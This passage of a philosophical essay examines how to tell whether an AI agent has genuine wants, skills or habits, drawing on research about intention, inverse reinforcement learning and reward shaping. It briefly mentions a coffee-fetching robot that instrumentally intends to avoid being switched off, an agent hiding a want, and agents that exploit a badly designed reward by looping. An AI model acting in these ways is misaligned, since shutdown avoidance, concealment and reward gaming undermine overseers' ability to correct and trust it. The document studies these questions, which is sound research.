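The difficult part is making sure the agent knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues note that if somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning also stay fixed after training unless somebody retrains them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent, while the trained policy generally isn't. By this standard, the token agent might be the product of a process that adapted, but unable to adapt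 further. A policy that reads signs or learns from what happens during an episode is harder to classify, since one fixed rule can produce very different behavior when its inputs change.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss "redirectability", which Alex Flint had proposed as a property that could help separate an agent from its surroundings. They found it unclear how to apply, because intervening on almost any part of a system changes where the whole system ends up. Editing the sign can change how many bridges the token agent finishes, but so can burning the planks. The agent's response is what matters, and we may not learn much about it from burning the planks.

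The ends their method identifies depend on which variables the observer puts in the model. If the real end is missing, the method labels the nearest causes of that end as ends instead. An observer who recorded tokens but not bridges would therefore conclude that the skilled agent wanted tokens for their own sake.

### Guaranteeing the bridge

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask what an agent would do if a result were guaranteed without its action. Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. He wouldn't start the fire if the money were certain to arrive, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

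In simplified form, suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed π′. It intends an outcome Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

where U is the agent's utility and E is its expected value. Fixing Y must make the alternative at least as good as what the agent actually does. Ward and colleagues also require that Y contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects such as the car.

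To apply this to the token agent, suppose again that one token raises the agent's expected score on the bridge task by b = 0.2 and that fetching it lowers the agent's utility by k = 0.1. Suppose also that the bridge is guaranteed, so that the agent scores as well on the task without the token as with it. The table gives utility relative to having no token and no guarantee.

| Agent | Fetches the token | Leaves it, bridge guaranteed | Gathering |
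|---|---:|---:|---|
| Skill only (w = 0) | 0.10 | 0.20 | Stops |
| Weak want (w = 0.05) | 0.15 | 0.20 | Stops |
| Strong want (w = 0.15) | 0.25 | 0.20 | Continues |

Gathering stops if w is smaller than k, as in the message task. An agent acting on habit would keep gathering, just as one with a strong want would, so the guarantee distinguishes a skill from a strong want but not a want from a habit.

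The experimenter has to guarantee more than that the bridge will stand. Tokens help the agent finish faster as well as more reliably, so a skilled agent with only that guarantee may keep gathering them to save time. Ward and colleagues allow for such cases by letting an agent intend several outcomes together. Alice might give to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes, and not give if any two of these benefits were missing. Only the agents' gathering is informative, because all three agents in the table may stop laying planks once the bridge is guaranteed.

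Guaranteeing the tokens instead would do little to distinguish the skilled agent from the one that wants them. If the tokens arrived by themselves, neither agent would need to fetch them, so both count as intending to have them. Ward and colleagues designed the definition to cover means as well as ends. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee thereby also intends to get the beans, run the machine and avoid being switched off. Showing that an AI intends to acquire resources therefore doesn't show that it has a standing want for them.

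Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility, in which one fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's behavior changes. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility. But they acknowledge that the behavioral version "covers a very broad range of systems", because it may apply to anything that adapts. They consider it more appropriate the better a system can be modeled as a rational agent, so someone still has to make Dennett's kind of judgment first.

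They tried the behavioral version on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and counted any real change in the meaning of its replies as a change of policy. This criterion is so loose that even a thermostat might intend a warm room, since it switches off the boiler when something else provides the heat. They told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. By this definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana". Christiano and Kokotajlo could both accept that conclusion, because the intention came from the prompt and another prompt could replace it.

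Another of their examples shows how a guarantee can change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case the extra sentence changed what it believed. Or it may have recognized them all along, and the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Similarly, the token agent might never have learned to read a sign announcing that the bridge will be built anyway, so if it kept gathering tokens, we couldn't be sure that it wanted them.

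### A causal model can serve any goal

Both tests require a system that responds sensibly when its surroundings change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, showed that if a system chooses optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can work out from its choices which things in that environment cause which, and with what probabilities. If the system is only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the system's shortfall as long as the shortfall is small. They conclude that any system this adaptable must have learned a causal model of its environment.

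The proof works by finding the points at which the system changes its mind. Suppose the token agent must cross a river that it can't see. Planks always work but are slow, for a score of 0.8. The ferry scores 1 if the water is calm and 0 if it's rough. Experimenters tell the agent that they will calm the water with probability r and otherwise leave it alone. If the water is naturally calm with probability p, the ferry's expected score is r + (1 − r)p, and the agent should switch from planks to the ferry when this rises above 0.8. If it switches at r = 0.5, then

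p = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The agent behaves as though the river is naturally calm 60 percent of the time, and if it is choosing optimally, that is the true figure. Richens and Everitt combine many such switching points to recover a whole network of causes.

This procedure recovers something like the agent's beliefs, but it takes the agent's goal as given. If the planks were worth only 0.7 to the agent, the same switch at r = 0.5 would imply p = 0.4. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility function, and they exclude changes to it. The experimenters could measure the value of the planks by controlling the river completely, since the agent would then switch when the chance of calm water equaled that value. But this would measure what the agent values on the river task, not what it would value under another sign.

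Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction. Given an accurate causal model, one can work out the best policy for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. The same knowledge of a river would serve an agent trying to cross it and an agent trying to stop others from crossing. This supports Christiano's distinction, since a system with everything it needs to get X can be just as well prepared to get Y. But an agent's choices reveal only the part of the environment that affects its current goal, so it could understand rivers and bridges thoroughly and know nothing about carrying messages.

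The proofs cover tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, such as predicting a label or choosing a crossing without altering the river, so they don't cover an agent that empties a yard of tokens. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title extends the conclusion to agents that act through their environment. More speculatively, Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments encourages systems to learn causal models, which could help them with tasks they never practiced. If that's right, we should expect broad training to produce redirectable skill, whether or not it also produces standing wants.

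### Wanting to follow instructions

Redirection may not reveal a want to follow instructions. Suppose the token agent values only complying with its sign. It builds a bridge under one sign and carries a message under the next, so by Christiano's test it has only a skill. But its target in both cases was to comply with the sign, and Kokotajlo could reasonably call that a want.

Changing what the sign says won't reveal this want, but other changes might. A tester could remove the sign and see whether the agent looks for one. Given a brush and paint, an agent that wants to satisfy whatever sign is on the wall might repaint it with an easier task, while an agent that wants to do what people asked would leave it alone. In ordinary yards, both could behave exactly like an agent that merely acts on signs when it sees them.

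OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions and to be helpful and harmless, so it isn't a neutral skill either. When a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged him to call for emergency help, although no prompt had given it that goal. Once he said an ambulance was coming, it advised him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that it intended to get him medical attention. If such concern for users persists across unrelated prompts, then by this view's own standard it is a standing want, which the designers tried to produce. The refusal to translate the C-4 instructions may be a similar case, in which a user couldn't redirect a translation skill because the system gave weight to something else. Resistance to redirection can therefore be a sign of a want that isn't dangerous.

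How hard a want is to change also depends on the method. A new sign may not change the token agent's want for tokens, but a few thousand more training episodes in which tokens buy nothing could remove it.

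## The view that a goal is an inner structure

How the agent works inside determines whether such retraining would remove the want everywhere or only on the tasks the agent practiced. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it also determines whether the agent had a want in the first place. They treat a goal as something inside a system that produces its behavior, so they take behavior as evidence of a goal, the way a fever is evidence of an infection.

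### Wants and perfect actors

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block reviews an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach that no want produces behavior by itself. A behaviorist might define wanting an ice cream cone as being disposed to grasp one when offered it. But a man who wants a cone won't grasp it if he thinks it's a tube of axle grease, or if he would rather not owe a favor in return. The definition therefore has to mention his other beliefs and desires, which the behaviorist also hoped to define in terms of behavior.

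Hilary Putnam took this further by imagining perfect actors, people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. Block thinks arguments like these refute behavioral definitions of belief and desire as well as pain. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted tokens, but wanted even more to hide this, could leave every useless token on the ground.

Dennett avoids the Chisholm-Geach problem by attributing beliefs and desires together. He has less to say about a want that wouldn't show in behavior under any circumstances, since attributing it wouldn't improve predictions.

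Ordinary descriptions of behavior may already assume an inner cause. Block points out that the motions of throwing something might be a dance to get ants off if they had a different mental cause. Similarly, a camera in the token agent's yard would record movements and disappearing tokens, and describing these as "gathering" may already go beyond what the camera recorded.

### Block's stored table

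Block's best-known example concerns intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. In it, programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on.

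The machine replies sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius until people learn his method. Block extends the example from conversation to behavior in general. If a robot's senses can register only finitely many inputs, programmers could in principle store a good response to every sequence of them.

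Block allows that thinking beings can work in different ways. If Martians behaved as people do but processed information very differently, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing the right behavior, such as looking it up, don't count as intelligent.

A similar table could copy a token agent that has a standing want. The table would search for hidden tokens, open gates to reach them and pick them up on message tasks. No part of it would represent tokens as worth getting, so someone who thinks a goal is an inner structure can deny that it wants them. Someone who thinks wanting is a pattern in behavior must say the table wants tokens as much as the original agent did.

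### Why nobody could build the table

The table would have to be impossibly large. Suppose an agent can make any of ten observations at each step, and a task lasts 20 steps. There are then 10^20 possible full histories, and the table needs an entry for each. At one byte per entry, these would fill a hundred million one-terabyte drives. A task of 100 steps would need 10^100 entries, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

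Training couldn't fill the table either. After a million episodes, an agent has gone through at most one in 10^14 of the possible 20-step histories. If it does well on new histories, it can't be looking up answers stored during training.

This affects what we can infer about real systems, but it doesn't refute Block's point about what intelligence is, since he needs the machine only to be possible in principle. A real agent that behaves well across so many histories must work out its actions by some method much shorter than the table. It could store a goal and plan toward it, or it could follow a collection of rules of thumb. The single rule "pick up any token in view" is shorter still. It ignores the agent's history, so it needs only ten entries, one for each current observation.

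The limit on size therefore rules out the full table but not the skill, want or habit accounts. It favors a stored goal most when reaching the same outcome takes very different actions in different situations, because a separate rule for each situation would take up more room. Even then, a stored goal is only more likely, since rules of thumb might still be compact enough and training might not find the shortest method.

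During training, a network can move from something like a table of memorized answers to a general method. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first, the network memorized its training problems, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general procedure and did well on new problems. It then lost the parts that had stored the memorized answers. The network ended up with a compact inner structure for adding numbers, which gives no reason to think it wanted anything.

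### Two machines that accept the same inputs

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from a research project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, uses an analogy based on finite automata from computer science. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string of symbols, moving between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. In a nondeterministic one, there may be several possible next states, and the machine accepts the string if at least one possible route ends in an accepting state.

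For every nondeterministic automaton, there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings, so nobody can tell them apart by what they accept. But they may differ greatly in size. For example, a nondeterministic automaton with 21 states can recognize strings of 0s and 1s in which the twentieth symbol from the end is a 1. A deterministic one has to keep track of the last 20 symbols, which takes 2^20 states, or more than a million.

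The post calls a machine *behaviorally* nondeterministic to the extent that nondeterminism gives the simpler description of what it accepts, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if it works that way inside. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic only in the behavioral sense. The post applies the same distinction to goal-directedness and honesty. An agent is behaviorally goal-directed if goals predict its actions better than other explanations do, and mechanistically goal-directed if its insides separate into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. Someone who usually says true things is behaviorally honest, and someone who cares about doing so is mechanistically honest.

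Adam Shimi, who co-wrote *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, objected in the comments that no real mechanism can be nondeterministic in this sense, only deterministic or random. A computer can simulate a nondeterministic automaton by tracking all the states it might be in, but the program that does so is deterministic. Whether the machine counts as deterministic therefore depends on whether one describes the program or the automaton it simulates. Similarly, a network could contain a goal under one description and only arithmetic under another.

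The post conjectures that behaviorally goal-directed agents will also be mechanistically goal-directed, perhaps provided that their goals are complicated enough and their environments diverse enough. It leaves open how much an agent could do with a "grab-bag" of heuristics. A program that solves mazes, for example, might rely on good rules of thumb or on depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up to try another. Shimi replied that the two kinds of program would behave alike only in the mazes used for training or testing. If they behaved alike in every maze, he thought, their internal differences wouldn't matter.

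Searching for the best action is not what people mean by having a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* says that an agent that does this usually seems goal-directed, but not if it selects actions beginning with the letter A. It also argues that an agent can be goal-directed without such a search, since many people are goal-directed without having a goal built in.

### The comparison with anger

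Shimi had defended the behavioral side in an earlier online discussion. He argued that people ask whether an AI is goal-directed because they want to know how safe and useful it will be. He thought that since both depend only on what the AI does, goal-directedness should too. On this view, two systems that always behaved alike would be equally goal-directed, even if one contained a vast lookup table and the other a little man making decisions. Researchers would still examine a system's insides to predict its behavior, but not to define what a goal is.

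One critic compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that people are angry helps us predict whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, perhaps because one is tired and goes to bed. Defining anger by behavior would also miss much of what it is, since angry people may only fantasize about punching someone, and people who aren't angry can pretend to be.

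Shimi answered that the difference between real and pretended anger doesn't matter for predicting whether someone will punch him, if the person would act identically in every possible situation either way. He conceded that his original argument probably failed, though he still thought systems with the same behavior should count as equally goal-directed. He also agreed that looking at a system's inner structure was the only practical way to find out how goal-directed it is.

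Another commenter found a gap in the original argument. Even if a property depends only on an object's size, a useful predictor of that property need not depend only on size. Similarly, a goal could help predict behavior by being one of its causes, without being a fact about behavior. The same commenter thought the most important reason to study goals was to say what humans want so that people can build AI that does it, and found a behavioral definition less natural for that purpose. Shimi accepted the logical criticism but said he was asking about AI systems, not primarily about people.

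The critic who brought up anger also refused to rely on the vast table. He didn't see how anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that always behaved alike without giving them basically the same thought processes. He argued that letting such a case shape the concept of a goal would be like asking a rocket engineer to use a concept of length suited to objects moving at the speed of light. This objection counts against both Shimi's and Block's use of the table. Anyone who wants to show that inner structure matters in practice needs a difference that could arise between systems people can build.

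### How the agents would change with further training

Further training can produce such a difference. Imagine token agents that know 100 tasks and pick up a token with probability

P(pick up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z measures how strongly the agent tends to pick up tokens on the current task. At z = 2 on every task, each agent picks up 88 percent of tokens. One agent stores a separate z for each task, as a table would. Another uses a single shared number for all of them. A third adds a shared number to a separate number for each task. All three currently have the same policy.

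Engineers then retrain the agents on the bridge task alone, with tokens that no longer buy anything, and stop when z for that task has fallen to −2. Suppose that each training step changes the third agent's shared number and bridge number equally. Each number then falls by 2, so z on the other tasks falls from 2 to 0.

| What the agent stores | Bridge task before | Bridge task after | Other 99 tasks after |
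|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A separate number for each task | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| One shared number | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Both, added together | 88% | 12% | 50% |

Updating a shared representation changes an agent's behavior on many tasks, while updating one entry in a table changes it on only one. This difference matters to an engineer who wants to remove an unwanted goal and needs to know whether a correction on a few tasks will carry over to the rest. Block's machine has a limitation similar to the table's. If programmers recorded its conversations last year, it can't discuss this year's news, and Block says they would have to reprogram it periodically. One piece of news can change many of a person's answers at once, but the programmers would have to change every stored conversation it affects.

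The spread of a correction across tasks shows that they share something inside the agent, but it need not be a goal. "Pick up any token in view" is a habit that operates on every task, so weakening it at bridges could weaken it everywhere. A shared belief that tokens buy useful things could produce the same result. A want would affect more than how the agent responds to visible tokens. If retraining weakened a want, the agent might also stop searching for hidden tokens or opening gates to reach them, though the retraining included neither. Even then, a changed belief about what tokens are worth could explain the result.

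How a correction spreads also depends on the training method. If the engineers hold the shared number fixed and train only the number for bridges, the third agent will learn the way the table does. The argument therefore shows how an agent's structure changes the effect of a particular kind of training. Anyone who treats responses to retraining as part of the pattern in behavior has to say which training methods count.

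### What researchers have found inside networks

To decide whether language models have beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for such internal states is strong.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They also trained *probes*, separate small programs meant to extract a piece of information from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The probes identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activations alone, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left games that began with one of them out of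 training. The model did just as well on those games, so it had not simply memorized the games it was trained on.

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also require a representation to have a causal effect on behavior, and they cite studies in which language models' outputs depended on the models' internal states. But a representation of an Othello board would be equally useful for trying to win, trying to lose, or just continuing a list of legal moves.

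Goldstein and Levinstein are much less certain about dispositions to act. AI agents that write software can break a large task into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails. This looks like acting on beliefs and desires, but users supply the goals, many sessions start without memory of earlier ones, and small changes to the prompt can greatly alter behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious objection to saying that language models have beliefs and desires. One response is that each session creates a new agent with its own desires. Another is that some stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior.

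Whether a model has goals is probably easier to determine if desires are inner representations, because researchers have complete access to the model's internal states. But even on this view, a representation has to play the right role in producing actions. If it doesn't guide behavior consistently from one prompt to the next, it may not count as a desire, so researchers still need evidence from behavior.

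Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness itself. They start by comparing two ways of generating a policy. One draws a reward function at random and finds a policy that is near-optimal for it, and the other simply picks actions at random. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random actions)

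They estimate this by training a classifier to tell which way a policy was generated. If both ways are equally common and the classifier gives probability p to the first, then G = p / (1 − p), so p = 0.8 gives a score of 4. They also compare policies for rewards attached to many situations with policies for *sparse* rewards, which are attached to only a few. They treat sparse rewards as a rough stand-in for simple goals.

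To apply this second comparison to a large network, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. They corrected some copies on every piece of text and others on one randomly chosen piece per sequence. A classifier trained on the models' activations could still tell the two groups apart after fine-tuning on a different collection of math problems. It also placed copies corrected on ten pieces per sequence between those two groups.

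This classifier detects how sparse a model's corrections were during training. That indicates goals only if sparse correction tends to produce them, which the experiment didn't test. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they couldn't independently establish which models were goal-directed, and that their classifiers may have learned quirks of the fine-tuning process. Related classifiers for policies in a simulated taxi game failed one check. When Xu and Rivera scrambled 70 to 80 of each policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated the policies about as goal-directed as before.

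Even a classifier that measured G perfectly wouldn't identify a system's goal. A policy scores highly if it is near-optimal for many reward functions, and Xu and Rivera suggest that such policies tend to be easy to redirect. Christiano would take being easy to redirect as a sign of skill. Gathering tokens helps with bridges, rivers and auctions, so an agent that gathers them could score highly without wanting tokens.

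*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticizes this approach because it depends on examples of goal-directed systems and the hope that a classifier will generalize from them. It also raises the problem of distinguishing a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it in under a certain number of minutes. A probe trained where tokens always buy planks has the same problem, because it may respond to tokens or to anything that buys planks.

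### Ends and means inside the agent

Suppose researchers find activations that encode where the nearest token is. When they edit these activations to indicate a token in the far corner, the agent walks there. The representation influences action, but the agent may be pursuing tokens as an end or as a means to something else. A skilled agent that uses tokens to build a bridge needs to know where they are just as much as an agent that wants them does.

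*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilize information about them. For the token agent, the useful intervention is on the task rather than the location of the tokens. In the earlier rule, the agent picks up a token if b_s + w > k, where b_s is the token's usefulness on the current task, w is its extra value to an agent that wants it, and k is the cost of fetching it. If researchers could find where the network represents b_s and set it to zero, an agent without a standing want would leave the token, while one with a strong want would still fetch it. This would carry out the message task inside the network and avoid a problem with the real one, in which the agent may gather tokens because it wrongly believes that messages need postage.

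The experiment works only if the network represents b_s, a token's usefulness on task s, separately from w, any extra value the token has. The network may instead compute only their sum, v_s = b_s + w, and compare that with k. This is enough to act correctly in the training yards, where v_s is always greater than k. Researchers could then measure how strongly the agent tends to fetch tokens on each task, but they would find no separate representation of how much of that tendency is a want. To find out, they would have to compare v_s across tasks, including tasks on which tokens are useless.

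## The view that there may be no fact to find

If a network computes only the sum of a token's usefulness and its extra value, researchers who look inside it won't find a separate want. One might conclude that "skilled at getting tokens" and "wanting tokens" are descriptions an observer picks, and that nothing about the agent makes either the correct one. The case for this view starts with the mathematics of *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of working out a reward function from behavior.

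### Every policy is the best way to pursue something

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more. Suppose an observer knows the policy π and how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, π is optimal for a reward function R if, for every action a,

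(P_π − P_a) V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP_π)^(−1) R

R lists the reward for each state. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a gives them under action a. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V is the expected total discounted reward from each state onward under the policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the policy's choice lead to expected later reward at least as high as any alternative would.

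Many reward functions meet this condition. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change whether a function meets it. A reward of zero everywhere always meets it, because V is then zero too and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is equally good under this reward, including gathering every token.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a second reward function that fits any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. It pays for actions instead of states:

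R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

An agent with this reward earns a point whenever it does what the policy does, so it can earn the maximum only by following the policy.

Neither reward function helps predict the agent. Every policy is optimal under zero reward, and R_π only restates the policy. Dennett would reject both for the same reason he rejected attributing to a lectern the desire to stay where it is. But an observer who rejects them relies on an idea of what a goal should be like, and that idea doesn't come from the behavior.

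### Dividing behavior into goals and mistakes

Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. People often aren't, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They divide behavior into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and limitations. A pair fits the agent's policy π if p(R) = π.

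They prove that every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits. The proof is one line long, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The table gives five pairs for a token agent that picks up useless tokens on message tasks. As before, the agent's penalty for fetching a token is k = 0.1.

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
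| Task points, plus 0.15 for each token it gets | Chooses the best action |
| Task points only | Overrates every token by 0.15 |
| Nothing | Follows this policy whatever it wants |
| To do exactly what it does | Chooses the best immediate action |
| The reverse of the first row | Chooses the worst action |

The agent in the first row follows the earlier rule and picks up a token if b + w > k. The agent in the second row overrates each token by e, so it picks one up if b + e > k. When e and w are both 0.15, the two agents make the same decision in every yard, whatever the values of b and k. Armstrong and Mindermann emphasize that watching an agent in more environments doesn't necessarily remove this kind of ambiguity.

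The ambiguity would matter to anyone trying to give the agent what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. If an assistant can't exclude any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under at least one of them will be at least half the maximum possible.

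Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair favors the wrong ones. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Applying a planner to its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. A programmer who already has the policy needs only a few more instructions to write the third or fourth pair in the table, so those pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. The fifth pair only adds two minus signs to the first, so the two are about equally simple, and a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

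A sensible account of a person contains more information than the policy does. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A planner that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong the bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and one person may change her mind about which choice was rational. Based on such examples, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair requires many decisions that the policy doesn't settle. They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is just "0".

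Even so, they write of a "true decomposition" that observers can't identify, which implies that there is a fact to get right. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Since neither behavior nor simplicity can produce this agreement, they infer that people share further assumptions, which they call normative, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Someone who doubts that there is a fact could reply that people merely share a habit of describing each other this way.

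The first two rows of the table show why this matters. If the agent overrates tokens because it thinks messages need postage, showing it that messages are free might change its behavior, and its policy would then differ from that of an agent that wants tokens. If no information or practice would reduce the overrating, the difference is much harder to find. Someone who thinks wanting is a pattern in behavior could say that such an agent wants tokens, and that "overrates" is another word for it. Someone who thinks a goal is an inner structure could still look for a difference in how the two agents work internally.

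### A bonus that changes nothing

Two reward functions can look different but make the same behavior optimal everywhere. Suppose the designers keep the reward for building a bridge, but add one point for every token the agent gains and subtract one for every token it spends. At the end of the episode, they take back any leftover tokens and subtract one point for each. Someone reading this reward function might say that the agent wants tokens and hates to lose them, whereas under the original it wants only the bridge.

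Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that additions of this kind leave the best policies unchanged. Let Φ(s), called a *potential*, be any function that gives a number to each state s. As the course notes *Inverse RL* give the formula, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the number of tokens the agent holds and γ is 1, so F is +1 when the agent gains a token and −1 when it loses one. Over an episode that passes through states s_0, s_1 and so on to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

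[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every term in the middle cancels, and the agent starts and ends with no tokens, so the total is zero whatever it does in between.

With γ = 1, this requires every episode to end at the same potential, so the designers have to collect any leftover tokens. If γ is less than 1, the episode can go on forever, but plain bonuses and penalties no longer cancel. At γ = 0.9, losing a point ten steps after gaining one offsets only 0.35 of the gain. The formula corrects for this by making the bonus for gaining a token slightly smaller and deducting a tenth of a point for every step the agent holds one.

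The same reasoning works from any point in an episode. The additions lower the expected total of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The gaps between actions also stay the same, so an agent that makes more mistakes when less is at stake would make the same mistakes.

The final charge is essential because, if the designers leave it out, the additions amount to a bonus of one point for every token the agent still holds at the end. Suppose the agent has three plans for a bridge task, with the task scores shown in the table.

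| Plan | Task score | With all the additions | Without the final charge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gather three tokens and spend them | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gather three tokens and keep them | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| Gather none | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With all the additions, the best plan is still to gather the tokens and spend them on the bridge. Without the final charge, the agent does best by hoarding the tokens and building the bridge slowly. Even a bonus of 0.07 points per token kept would change its choice, since three kept tokens would add 0.21 points and hoarding loses only 0.20. Anyone could detect this agent's want from its behavior in an ordinary yard.

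The full set of additions makes no such difference in any environment. On a message task, an agent that picked up a useless token would gain a point, lose that point at the end, and finish with less reward than if it had left the token alone. So it leaves the token, as the agent with the original reward does. If two observers know all this and still argue over whether an agent with the additions "wants" tokens, then by Chalmers's test they disagree only about how to count its reward, and not about its choices.

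This equivalence holds for agents that choose according to the total reward they expect. An agent that considered only the next step would collect useless tokens for the bonus. The additions can also affect how a system learns, but Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that changing the learner's starting estimates has the same effect. If one learner receives the additions and another instead starts with estimates of its actions' values based on the same potential, the two make identical updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behavior is indistinguishable. One observer could say that the first learner is getting rewards for tokens, and another that it started out optimistic about situations in which it has them.

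Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward function may alter the best policy, except adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive number. The standing want w may therefore alter the best policy, because it rewards the agent for getting a token and never subtracts that reward later. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known training failures to bonuses that aren't based on a potential. An agent that gained a point for each token it picked up and lost nothing for dropping one could spend the whole episode dropping a token and picking it up again.

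### Missing cheese and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that the problem goes beyond a few interchangeable reward functions. Several of their examples concern MacDermott and colleagues' score for how well a goal predicts behavior. In one, a mouse wanders a grid that contains no cheese. All routes are equally good for getting cheese because none leads to any, so a mouse that wants cheese may move just like one that doesn't. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every route is then optimal for reaching the black hole, so the mouse could count as pursuing it.

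In both examples, as in the result about zero reward, the mouse's actions make no difference to how well the goal is achieved. The score for wanting the missing cheese is 0, as one might hope. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get in that grid, so it doesn't show that this mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but an experimenter could test this by putting cheese in the grid.

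Their problem of granularity is harder to solve. Suppose the mouse does run to the cheese. It may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. One can always make a goal's description more specific by adding another condition, and behavior that fits the shorter description may also fit the longer one. The token agent could similarly want tokens, brass tokens, or tokens found in walled yards.

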